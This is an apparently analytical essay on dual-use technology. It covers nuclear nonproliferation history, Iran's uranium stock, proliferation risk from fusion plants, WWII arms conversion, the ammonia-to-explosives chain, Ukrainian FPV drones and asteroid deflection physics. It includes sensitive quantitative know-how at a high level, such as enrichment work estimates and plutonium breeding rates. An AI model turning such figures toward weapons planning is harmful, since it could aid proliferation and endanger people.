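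*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes reducing what needs inspecting. It classes an activity as "dangerous" if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material, or turning that material into a weapon. An international authority would own the uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and would do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries and companies would be free to use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, in which an added isotope makes the fissile material unsuitable for bombs. The report's consultants thought that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

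The plan would have made cheating easier to recognize. Any government with its own enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, so nobody would have needed to prove what the plant was for.

Denaturing turned out to be the weakest part. In April 1946 twelve Manhattan Project scientists, two of them from Lilienthal's board, issued a clarification, which accompanies the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that a country would probably need one to three years to build a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant would need only some months. Low-enriched uranium is uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238, and the table above shows in SWU the work of removing the uranium-238.

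The consultants also classed a reactor as dangerous if it could make bomb material after "relatively minor operational changes". Most of today's power reactors would probably count as dangerous by that standard, because their fuel is mostly uranium-238 and an operator can remove it early. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats electricity as a by-product of making plutonium, and suggests that plutonium production may be the most dangerous operation.

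The United States presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the talks stalled. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

President Eisenhower then chose almost the opposite policy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, he proposed that governments share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. The United States helped other countries to obtain research reactors, trained their scientists and published much of the chemistry of reprocessing. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, member countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and accepted inspections. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognized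 nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so governments had settled on roughly the arrangement that Lilienthal's board had rejected, in which countries run the dangerous plants themselves and inspectors check on them.

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors aim to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react, because they cannot physically stop a government from taking the material. They therefore check material more often if it can be turned into a weapon quickly. They aim to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but ordinary reactor fuel only about once a year.

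### India's "peaceful" explosion

India showed how a civilian programme could lead to a bomb. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The reactor started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had a reprocessing plant, which it justified as a step towards future reactors that would run on plutonium. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and so denied that it had broken its promise. India had not signed the NPT, and IAEA safeguards did not cover the reactor.

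Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the device in 1972, less than two years before the test. But India had spent well over a decade building the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the skilled workforce, all of which had plausible civilian uses. For most of that time, its ability to build a weapon grew without the country having openly decided to build one.

The plutonium came from a research reactor rather than a power station, so the case is more relevant to reprocessing than to nuclear electricity. In response, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology more tightly than sales of ordinary power reactors.

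### Iran

Unlike India, Iran joined the NPT, ratifying it in 1970 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN watchdog calls on Iran*). Its government has long insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments maintain that Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. No other country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state has produced such material. According to Saudi Gazette, the IAEA's yardstick is that about 42 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran's stock was therefore theoretically enough for ten.

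By the formula above, producing that 60 per cent stock took about 55,000 SWU, and enriching all of it to 90 per cent would have taken only about 1,300 more. Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent. Even if all of that was at the full 5 per cent, it would have yielded only slightly more weapons-grade uranium than the 60 per cent stock, and would have needed about 17,500 SWU of further enrichment.

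Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running. Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped enrichment, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived. The bombing therefore left Iran with its engineers' knowledge and probably with its most important nuclear material. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

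In the quarter before the IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency's inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. The agency had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months. In June it had reported that it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It also could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make them.

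Inspectors are also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they have never seen. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the new plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the IAEA thinks much of the 60 per cent uranium was also stored. Even a small plant would matter, because enriching enough of that uranium for one bomb would take only about 130 SWU.

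None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that having the stock does not mean having a weapon. Iran says it is refusing access because the United States keeps threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Iran has also asked the IAEA to protect confidential information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of Iran's programme. The IAEA answers that Iran cannot suspend its treaty obligations under any circumstances, though Grossi has insisted that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

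The strikes almost certainly lengthened the time Iran would need to rebuild a large enrichment industry. But they also ended monitoring of the material Iran could use to build a first bomb fastest, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how long building one would take.

### What fusion plants would change

Lilienthal's board thought controlled fusion would remain impossible for the foreseeable future. Glaser (2025), in *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*, cites an industry survey that counted at least 53 companies trying to commercialize it, with about $10 billion in funding. Most designs fuse deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and each reaction releases a fast neutron. The neutrons strike lithium in a surrounding blanket, producing more tritium to keep the plant running.

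A fusion plant needs no uranium and makes no plutonium in normal use. But if an operator put uranium in the blanket, the neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025) summarizes calculations that Glaser and the physicist Robert Goldston published in 2012. They estimated that a plant with 1,500 megawatts of fusion power and a low concentration of uranium in its blanket could make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a month, and that more aggressive methods could yield 8 to 10 kilograms a week.

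*Yinsen* (2026), a design study for a small fusion reactor for ships and remote sites, gives much lower figures. Even the most aggressive loading would produce only 1.4 to 3.7 kilograms of fissile material per year at full power, so 8 kilograms would take roughly two to six years. The reactor has about an eighth of the power of Glaser's example, but that explains only part of the difference, and the rest must come from the design and from what each calculation assumes about the blanket. The designers have an interest in a reassuring answer, but the study also points out that the operator would need a reprocessing plant to recover the material, which is a real obstacle.

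Specialists have mostly treated the danger of fusion plants being used to make weapons material as remote. According to *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), they tend to assume that a country that wanted a bomb would use fission technology first. The paper cites a 2013 review by Franceschini and colleagues, which found that fusion plants could in theory make weapons material faster than fission reactors, from less starting material and with a less radioactive product. The assumption that countries would use fission first seems sound while fusion plants do not exist, but it would be weaker if many countries had fusion plants and no fission industry.

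An ordinary fusion plant has no use for uranium or thorium (another metal that neutrons can make fissile), so finding either in the blanket would be a clear warning to inspectors. Fission in a contaminated blanket would also give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through any shielding, and *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (2025) proposes looking for them. A fairly small detector should be able to detect production of 8 kilograms of plutonium in a month. Slower production would be harder to detect, as would production in a molten-salt blanket, which gives off more antineutrinos of its own. The *Yinsen* reactor has such a blanket and would produce material slowly, which would make production there hard to detect but would also make the reactor a poor choice for anyone who wanted material quickly. Detection would not stop a government that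 had already expelled the inspectors.

Tritium is a separate problem. Nuclear-armed states add a few grams to a warhead to increase its yield, while a 1,500-megawatt fusion plant would burn more than 80 kilograms a year. An accounting error of 0.1 per cent could therefore hide enough for many warheads. However, tritium cannot replace fissile material, so it would mainly help countries that already had bombs or were close to building them.

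Many fusion designs also call for lithium enriched in lithium-6, the isotope that yields tritium most readily. Thermonuclear weapons use it too. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) proposes that the industry find a "fusion grade" that is enough to run a plant but well below the purity that weapons might require. Uranium has a similar division between reactor fuel and weapons-grade material, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches reactor grade. Whether a limit on lithium would work better depends on how much of the enrichment work is needed to reach fusion grade.

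Regulators have yet to decide how closely to supervise fusion. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) notes that NPT safeguards don't cover fusion, and compares extending them to it with relying on existing export controls for dual-use goods. Glaser recommends that engineers choose designs that make military use difficult and involve the IAEA early. This advice is most useful before the first commercial plants open, because changing a design is cheaper than rebuilding a reactor. A fusion plant can make fissile material only if it is supplied with uranium or thorium. The 1946 plan would have put both under international control, so it may still be useful here.

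### Many reactors, few bombs

About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and many more have had research reactors, but only nine have nuclear weapons. The first five built their bombs before they had commercial nuclear power. Israel has nuclear weapons but no nuclear power stations. No country is publicly known to have made its first bomb with plutonium from a commercial power reactor.

Most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel from abroad and have neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant. Without one of these, they cannot turn reactor fuel into weapons material. This is strong evidence against the idea that a country with reactors will sooner or later build a bomb, and it means that counting reactors exaggerates how many countries are close to a weapon.

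Some civilian nuclear technology has reached weapons programmes, which weakens the case that it is harmless. India used a research reactor to produce weapons material. Pakistan's enrichment programme relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a civilian enrichment company.

The record also reflects decades of effort to stop countries from turning reactor programmes into weapons programmes. Taiwan, like India, did secret weapons work and had a Canadian research reactor of much the same type. The United States forced Taiwan to shut the reactor down in 1988. Countries like Taiwan count as having reactors and no bombs, but they provide little evidence of what would have happened without the pressure.

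Other countries could build a bomb and have chosen not to. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it stored in Britain and France, which is enough for more than 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. It has its own enrichment and reprocessing technology, and its nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards. Its restraint over several decades shows that being able to build a bomb quickly does not make a government want one. But the plutonium will remain usable for thousands of years, so every future Japanese government will have to decide again not to use it in weapons.

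## Steel, machinery and ammonia: how civilian industry turns to arms production

Most weapons contain nothing as scarce as plutonium. Making them in quantity takes metal, explosives, engines and skilled people, and a large civilian economy already has most of these. In 1940 the United States led the world in making cars and steel, and so had the latent capacity to make tanks, but it built only 309. In 1943 it built 29,500, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996). How fast a country can use such latent capacity depends on how much of a civilian factory is still useful once the product changes.

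### The steps of conversion

Basic materials move most easily from civilian to arms production. A steel mill can supply a tank plant instead of a car maker by changing little more than the alloy and shape of its steel. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, cites the car industry's estimate that it used 18 per cent of the country's steel and half its rubber in 1939, so ending car production would free a lot of both. Aircraft consist mostly of aluminium, though, and car makers used less than 10 per cent of the country's supply. According to the next chapter, *The Production Record*, aluminium shortages held up aircraft makers until the summer of 1943. Part of the trouble was that manufacturers with enough raw aluminium could still lack forgings or high-strength sheet.

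Only some machine tools, the lathes, drills, presses and grinders that shape metal, can be switched from civilian to arms production. A general-purpose lathe can cut almost any round part. Single-purpose machines made American car factories very productive in peacetime, but a machine designed to drill all the holes in one engine block is of little use for anything else. The Office for Emergency Management's *Conversion*, a wartime government booklet, estimated that a quarter of the American car industry's facilities were already making military vehicles and that another quarter were too specialized for war work. The remaining half needed extensive retooling and extra machines. British car makers found conversion easier because they sold too few cars of each model to justify buying many single-purpose machines.

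Tooling means the attachments that fit a machine to one particular part. A jig holds the part and guides the cutter, and a die is a shaped block that a press uses to form metal. A car factory that switches to aircraft needs almost all new tooling, because the parts have different shapes. When American aircraft makers began their big expansion in 1940, their jigs, dies, tools, materials and other production equipment cost more than the new buildings.

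Workers and managers bring general skills but have to learn the new product. Good tooling shortens the training, because the jig supplies some of the accuracy that used to depend on the worker. Before the war, skilled mechanics built each American aircraft from the floor up and adjusted the parts until they fitted. The industry could not have trained enough people to work that way as its workforce grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Many of the newcomers were unskilled. Experienced managers were harder to find. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each five years later.

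Designs can move between companies much faster than factories can change. Packard, a maker of luxury cars, built the British Rolls-Royce Merlin engine under licence, while Ford and Buick built engines designed by Pratt & Whitney. The difficulty was that designs kept changing as pilots found faults in combat.

Final assembly often needs a new building. In October 1940 the American air force judged that car factories lacked the space and clearance to assemble aircraft on a large scale without extensive alterations. But the factories could still make parts, and so could much smaller firms. British officials counted about 25,000 pieces in a tank, 5,000 of them different, and put them on display so that manufacturers could pick out the ones they could make. A firm that made eyelets for shoes and corsets began making aircraft rivets with almost no change in machinery. Spreading the work could add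 10 per cent to the cost, because someone had to transport and inspect the pieces. The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942) gives similar American examples, including a maker of orange squeezers that switched to making gauges.

### Detroit, 1940 to 1944

American industry began converting to arms production well before the country entered the war. British and French orders roughly quadrupled its capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the US government's own programme started in June 1940. The official history suggests that these orders brought peak American aircraft production forward by as much as a year.

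Car makers were reluctant to switch to arms production. They were enjoying their best sales since 1929, and no company would convert its factories and lose market share unless its rivals did the same. The government therefore paid for new plants and tools. Car companies said that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could do military work, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry put the figure at 50 per cent. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day without cutting car production. Officials rejected his plan, and according to the official history, the air force was short of bombers, not fighters. By June 1942 car makers had turned roughly two-thirds of their machine tools over to military production. Even the union had underestimated how much could be converted, although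 it was probably wrong to think that car production could continue as before.

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942 to direct industry. The Board halted production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January, though *The Auto Industry Goes to War* puts the end of car production at 22 February. About 520,000 unsold cars went into a stockpile for drivers whom officials considered essential. Workers broke the old machines out of their foundations with jackhammers, rebuilt the conveyors and sent half-finished car parts back to the steel mills. The Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, explained the hurry to trade editors in February 1942 by saying that a weapon made then was worth ten made in 1943. From the second quarter of 1943, the Board also controlled who received steel, copper and aluminium.

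American factories made 88,430 tanks and about 2.4 million military trucks during the war, and 802,161 aircraft engines between July 1940 and August 1945. Car companies built well over half of the engines. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* estimates that the United States made 12 per cent of the world's combat munitions in 1941 and almost 45 per cent in 1944.

Trucks came first because an army truck is much like a civilian one. Vehicles and their parts, which required little or no conversion, made up more than 70 per cent of the car industry's military output in 1940. Gropman notes that the hundreds of thousands of trucks the United States sent to the Soviet Union made Soviet ground forces far more mobile.

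Aircraft engines were a much bigger change, even for companies that had made car engines for decades. In *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft, took 93 operations in the Allison and 25 in the Cadillac. If each operation took equally long, machines that made 100 car rods a day would make only about 27 aircraft rods, and the factory would first have to tool up for the extra operations. The gap was smaller for the crankshaft, which took 80 operations against 62, but the Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces where the Cadillac's had one. An aircraft engine has to deliver far more power for its weight than a car engine, so machinists cut away surplus metal and smooth the surfaces where cracks might start.

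Geschelin described factories that converted with virtually no new machine tools. That can't have been typical of the aircraft programme, where about 61 per cent of the expansion money the air force oversaw went on machinery and equipment and only 35 per cent on buildings.

| Change | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| Building a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
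| Switching an aircraft plant to a different type | 28 months |
| Building a new aircraft-engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
| Expanding an aircraft plant already in production | 21 months |

Converting a car-engine factory took about as long as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as the plant took to build. A plant that took 28 months to switch from one type of aircraft to another lost less than 28 months of output, because it usually kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one.

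Because of these delays, American aircraft production relied on older plants in the first year of the war. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced an aircraft, and none reached full production before 1943. From 1940 to 1944, new assembly plants made a little more than 35 per cent of American airframes by weight, while twelve prewar plants, all greatly enlarged, made more than half. Most of the aircraft engines, however, came from new plants. The government paid 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft factories between 1940 and 1945.

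Gropman concludes that conversion alone could not have produced all the munitions the United States needed. He also thinks that people who call the country's wartime production a "miracle" overlook how favourable the conditions were. The country had more than 8 million unemployed people in 1940, plentiful raw materials, and an ocean on either side to keep enemy bombers away. Britain and the Soviet Union raised their output impressively without that protection. However, a country that starts with full employment has to take every arms worker from another job.

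### The delays at Willow Run

At Willow Run in Michigan, Ford tried to build bombers the way it built cars. In 1940 Henry Ford announced that he could produce 1,000 aircraft a day. The government financed a huge factory for the B-24, a four-engined bomber, and Ford delivered the first complete aircraft in September 1942. A year later, deliveries were so far behind schedule that the air force's supply command suggested taking over the plant's management.

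Senators who investigated delays at Ford's Willow Run bomber plant blamed a shortage of workers and changes in the design, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). More than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces. Ford's methods made the design changes more expensive. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes how the company replaced the aircraft industry's soft metal dies with hard steel ones, which were more precise and lasted longer. But steel dies are slow to make and hard to alter, so they suit a car that stays the same for a year better than a bomber that engineers keep revising.

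To solve this, the air force left the assembly lines alone as far as possible and altered the finished aircraft elsewhere. It set up 28 modification centres during the war, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. These workers added guns and armour, fitted new radio equipment and adapted aircraft for deserts or the Arctic. The centres therefore used up part of the labour that mass production saved in the factory.

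Willow Run eventually succeeded. The Henry Ford museum reports that it built 453 bombers in April 1944, about one per working hour, while the official history gives its best month as August, with 428. By weight, the plant's output in its best month was half that of the entire German airframe industry in its own best month. But Ford delivered only about 1,300 of its 6,791 complete B-24s before 1944, so the largest bomber factory in the country would have made little difference in a shorter war.

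### Ammonia: fertilizer and explosives

In the chemical industry, civilian and military products can share much of their production process. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but most crops cannot use it in that form because the atoms are bound tightly in pairs. "Fixing" nitrogen means splitting these pairs and combining the atoms with other elements. The Haber-Bosch process, which the German company BASF brought into production in 1913, combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia.

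Ammonia reacts with sulphuric acid to form ammonium sulphate, a fertilizer. If manufacturers instead react the ammonia with oxygen and dissolve the resulting gases in water, they get nitric acid. They make TNT by using this acid to add nitrogen and oxygen to toluene, a liquid fuel obtained from coal or oil. Ammonia and nitric acid together form ammonium nitrate, which can be used as a fertilizer or in explosives.

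A country with a fertilizer industry therefore has the nitrogen it needs for explosives, but it may still lack acid plants, toluene, factories that can make explosives safely, and lines that fill shells. Germany was in roughly this position in 1914. It had relied on sodium nitrate from Chile to make nitric acid, and by the end of the year the British navy had cut off the supply. *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) describes BASF's response. In October 1914, the company's Carl Bosch promised that an enlarged plant at Oppau would meet much of the army's need by the following spring, and BASF began making nitric acid from ammonia in May 1915.

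Seven months is less than a third of the time American companies later needed to bring an aircraft-engine plant into full production. BASF was faster partly because it already made ammonia and had to add only the later steps. It was also lucky that in July 1914, just before the war, its chemists had found an iron-based catalyst for turning ammonia into nitric acid. The usual catalyst was platinum, which came mainly from Russia.

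### Did the Haber-Bosch process keep Germany fighting?

Travis's account shows that Germany had two important sources of nitrogen during the First World War besides the Haber-Bosch process. One was the ammonia that gas works and coke ovens gave off as a by-product of heating coal, which German plants were already turning into nitric acid before the war. The other was calcium cyanamide, a solid fertilizer made with large amounts of electricity. Treating it with steam released ammonia, which could go to the explosives industry. Travis calls it erroneous to believe that "Haber factories" almost alone enabled Germany to keep fighting, although it is often claimed that the country would have run out of explosives early in the war without the Haber-Bosch process.

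Hoechst, a dye company, bought a large share of a cyanamide works at Knapsack at the end of 1914 and expanded it the following year. By 1918 Hoechst was making the equivalent of 375 tons of pure nitric acid a day, compared with 140 tons at BASF, so German explosives depended on much more than BASF's own acid plant. Hoechst also used ammonia from BASF, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its acid came from cyanamide.

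France's experience partly shows what a country could do without Haber-Bosch. It raised its cyanamide output from 7,500 tons in 1913 to 100,000 tons in 1917. But the Allies could still import Chilean nitrate, and France bought explosives from the United States, so its experience doesn't prove that Germany could have managed on cyanamide and coal alone.

By the end of the First World War, the Haber-Bosch process had overtaken rival methods of fixing nitrogen, which Germany needed for both fertilizer and explosives. Without the process, Germany would have had to fire fewer shells, grow less food or build many more cyanamide plants. Haber-Bosch was therefore a major part of the German war effort, but it did not sustain that effort alone.

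### Muscle Shoals and the wartime ammonia plants

In the United States, ammonia production mostly moved in the other direction, from munitions to farming. During the First World War, the government built two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, beside the site of a planned hydroelectric dam. One used a version of the Haber process and never worked properly. The other used the cyanamide process and was ready only as the war ended in November 1918. Both then stood largely idle while Congress argued about what to do with them.

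In 1933 the site passed to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a new federal agency, which used it for fertilizer research and production. When war threatened again, the TVA built a modern ammonia plant there because the site's cyanamide process was out of date. By 1942 Muscle Shoals was supplying ammonium nitrate for munitions, and from 1943, as military demand eased, the TVA began selling it to farmers. Within 25 years, the site had gone from weapons to fertilizer, back to weapons and back to fertilizer.

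The government built ten other ammonia plants for munitions during the Second World War. According to CropWatch's *WWII Nitrogen Production Issues in Age of Modern Fertilizers* (2015), they were producing 730,000 tons a year by the end of the war and had capacity for 1.6 million. Several passed to private companies, and cheap nitrogen helped raise American farmers' use of chemical fertilizer from about 2 million tons a year in the mid-to-late 1940s to more than 7 million by 1960. New crop varieties, better machinery and advice from agricultural scientists also contributed.

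Ammonium nitrate was still dangerous when former munitions plants made it as fertilizer. In April 1947, a ship loaded with about 2,100 tonnes of this fertilizer, meant to help Europe grow food, caught fire at Texas City and exploded, killing nearly 600 people.

A large fertilizer industry doesn't guarantee a large supply of explosives. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States was one of the world's biggest producers of ammonia, but it had not made TNT since 1986. The army didn't award a contract for a new TNT plant until November 2024. *Conventional Munitions Industrial Base* argues that experience in commercial production generally cannot be converted to making munitions. The Second World War shows that this claim is too strong for engines and vehicles, but it is much more plausible for explosives, where a beginner's mistake can destroy the factory. The latent capacity to make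 explosives shrinks as plants close and skilled workers retire, even when the civilian industry that supplies the raw materials is thriving.

### Small drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has also produced a weapon that can be converted from civilian technology far more quickly. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers by watching live video through goggles. Hobbyists developed these drones for racing, and their motors, batteries, cameras and control boards were on sale around the world before the full-scale invasion began. The military version adds an explosive charge and, usually, a radio link that is harder to jam.

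Assembling drones takes a workshop, hand tools and briefly trained workers. A group can start within weeks or months, whereas converting an American car-engine factory took 23 months. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of a million drones for 2024. Ukraine's Defence Ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. In June 2025 Zelensky said that Ukraine could make more than 8 million drones of all types a year but lacked the money to buy that many.

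An FPV drone costs roughly $500 and typically carries a kilogram or two of explosive. At one kilogram each, 4.5 million drones would carry 4.5 kilotons, less than a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The drones are effective because a pilot can steer a small charge into the weakest part of a vehicle. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones were responsible for 60 to 70 per cent of the damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, a failure rate an army can accept when the weapon is so cheap.

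Conversion is quick because other manufacturers have already installed the machinery, which is the slow part. Chinese factories equipped themselves for civilian customers and now make most of the world's small drone motors and batteries, along with the magnets inside the motors. Ukraine and Russia could both buy these parts without making the same investment, and both armies came to depend on them.

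This dependence is a weakness for Ukraine because China can restrict exports, and in September 2024 it tightened its controls on several types of drone component. Ukrainian companies have started making more of the parts themselves. In March 2025 one of them, Vyriy, delivered 1,000 drones that it described as free of Chinese components. However, factories that make their own motors and circuit boards still need magnets and chips. As Ukraine takes over more of the supply chain, it has to build more of the kind of specialized plants that took American companies years to build.

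Drone designs change even faster than bomber designs did at Willow Run. When Russian and Ukrainian forces learned to jam radio links, drone makers on both sides changed frequencies, then introduced drones that trail an optical fibre and need no radio. A small workshop can make such changes in days or weeks because it has few expensive dies to scrap. Defenders can also adapt quickly, with nets, jammers and drones that hunt other drones, so a design that works well may be nearly useless within months.

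Armies that use drones still need heavy industry. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but delivered only about half by the deadline. Europe had plenty of steel but too few factories to make explosives and fill shells. An army may have to wait several years for enough shells, even if it can get a million drones in one year.

### What steel output measures

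Governments and scholars have long used steel as a rough measure of a country's ability to fight. The Allies limited German steel production after 1945 for this reason. The best-known academic measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the political scientist J. David Singer and colleagues in the Correlates of War project developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It takes a country's share of the world total for each of six things and averages them:

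index = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military personnel + military spending) ÷ 6

Steel and energy serve as measures of industry. Steel goes into ships, guns, railways and the machines that make other machines, while energy use is a rough measure of overall industrial activity. Both are easy to count, and historians can trace them back to the nineteenth century, which allows comparisons between countries over long periods.

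The index fits the American case quite well, allowing for the delay. In 1940 the United States had a huge steel industry but made far fewer tanks than Germany's 1,450. By 1943, on Gropman's figures, it was making more tanks in a year than Germany made in the whole war. Its steel output in 1940 was a good guide to what it could produce three years later, but not immediately.

The amount of steel was seldom the main limit on making weapons. At an assumed 30 tonnes each, the 88,430 American tanks would have contained about 2.7 million tonnes of metal, or around 3 per cent of the steel the country made in 1944 alone. How a government uses its steel can matter more than how much it has. In 1942 the Soviet Union made about 8 million tonnes of steel and more than 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns. Germany and the territories it controlled made more than three times as much steel but fewer than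 half as many of these vehicles.

The index also ignores quality. The United States made about 80 million tonnes of steel in 2024, almost exactly as much as in 1944, although its economy and weapons had changed greatly. China made about a billion tonnes, more than half the world's total. That share adds nearly nine percentage points to China's score, while steel adds less than one to America's. China's lead reflects real capacity, especially in shipbuilding. But the same formula ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet economy collapsed. The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that such measures count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its people.

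Steel output is also a poor guide to how many small drones a country can field, because they contain very little steel, take little energy to make, and most of their parts may have been imported. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases, damaging or destroying some of the heavy bombers that Russia uses to launch missiles. Ukraine did this when its steel output was about a third of its prewar level. A better estimate of what a country can build quickly would also include its machine tools, electronics, explosives plants and access to foreign parts. Steel is still a reasonable guide to how many ships, shells and armoured vehicles a country could produce in a long war.

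## Asteroid deflection: small pushes and large impacts

A drone pilot can destroy a tank with a kilogram of explosive by steering it to the right spot. Steering an asteroid, a rocky or metallic body that orbits the sun, could do far more damage, because a large one already carries more energy than any bomb. *Deflection* means changing an asteroid's course, usually to stop it from hitting the earth, but a similar change to a different asteroid could in principle cause an impact. Hardly any other technology could release as much energy relative to the energy put in, but an asteroid would be a poor weapon for almost anyone alive today.

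### The leverage of a small push

Consider an asteroid 300 metres across that is twice as dense as water. Its mass is about 28 billion kilograms. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, give 20 kilometres per second as a typical impact speed. At that speed, the asteroid's kinetic energy is:

½ × 28 billion kg × (20,000 m/s)² = 5.6 billion billion joules

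This is about 1,300 megatons, or two-thirds of the combined yield of all the world's usable nuclear warheads.

Now suppose that somebody changes the asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second ten years before it reaches the earth. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the asteroid ends up roughly 6,300 kilometres from where it would have been. That is almost exactly the earth's radius. The push could turn a direct hit into a near miss, or a near miss into a hit. In the ideal case it takes very little energy:

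½ × 28 billion kg × (0.02 m/s)² = 5.6 million joules

An eighth of a kilogram of petrol contains that much. The impact would release a million million times more.

The leverage is so large because energy depends on the square of speed, and the impact speed is a million times the speed of the push. But a push needs time to move the asteroid far enough. With a tenth of the warning, the push has to be ten times faster, which takes a hundred times the energy. The table shows this for the same asteroid. The last column is for an asteroid that has to move by the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

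| Time before arrival | Push to move it one earth radius | Impact energy ÷ ideal energy of that push | Push to move it the distance to the moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 cm/s | 1 million million | 1.2 m/s |
| 1 year | 20 cm/s | 10 thousand million | 12 m/s |
| 1 month | 2.4 m/s | 70 million | 150 m/s |
| 1 day | 74 m/s | 74,000 | 4.4 km/s |

These figures treat the asteroid as a solid ball drifting in a straight line. In a real orbit, a push along the direction of travel changes how long the asteroid takes to circle the sun, so it arrives earlier or later each time round. After several orbits, the shift is about three times the straight-line figure, so a push of 0.7 centimetres per second would be enough in the ten-year case. A sideways push mostly makes the asteroid weave about its old path, so it is much easier to control when the asteroid arrives than to control its path. The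 earth's gravity also pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss, which makes the target about a fifth wider at this speed.

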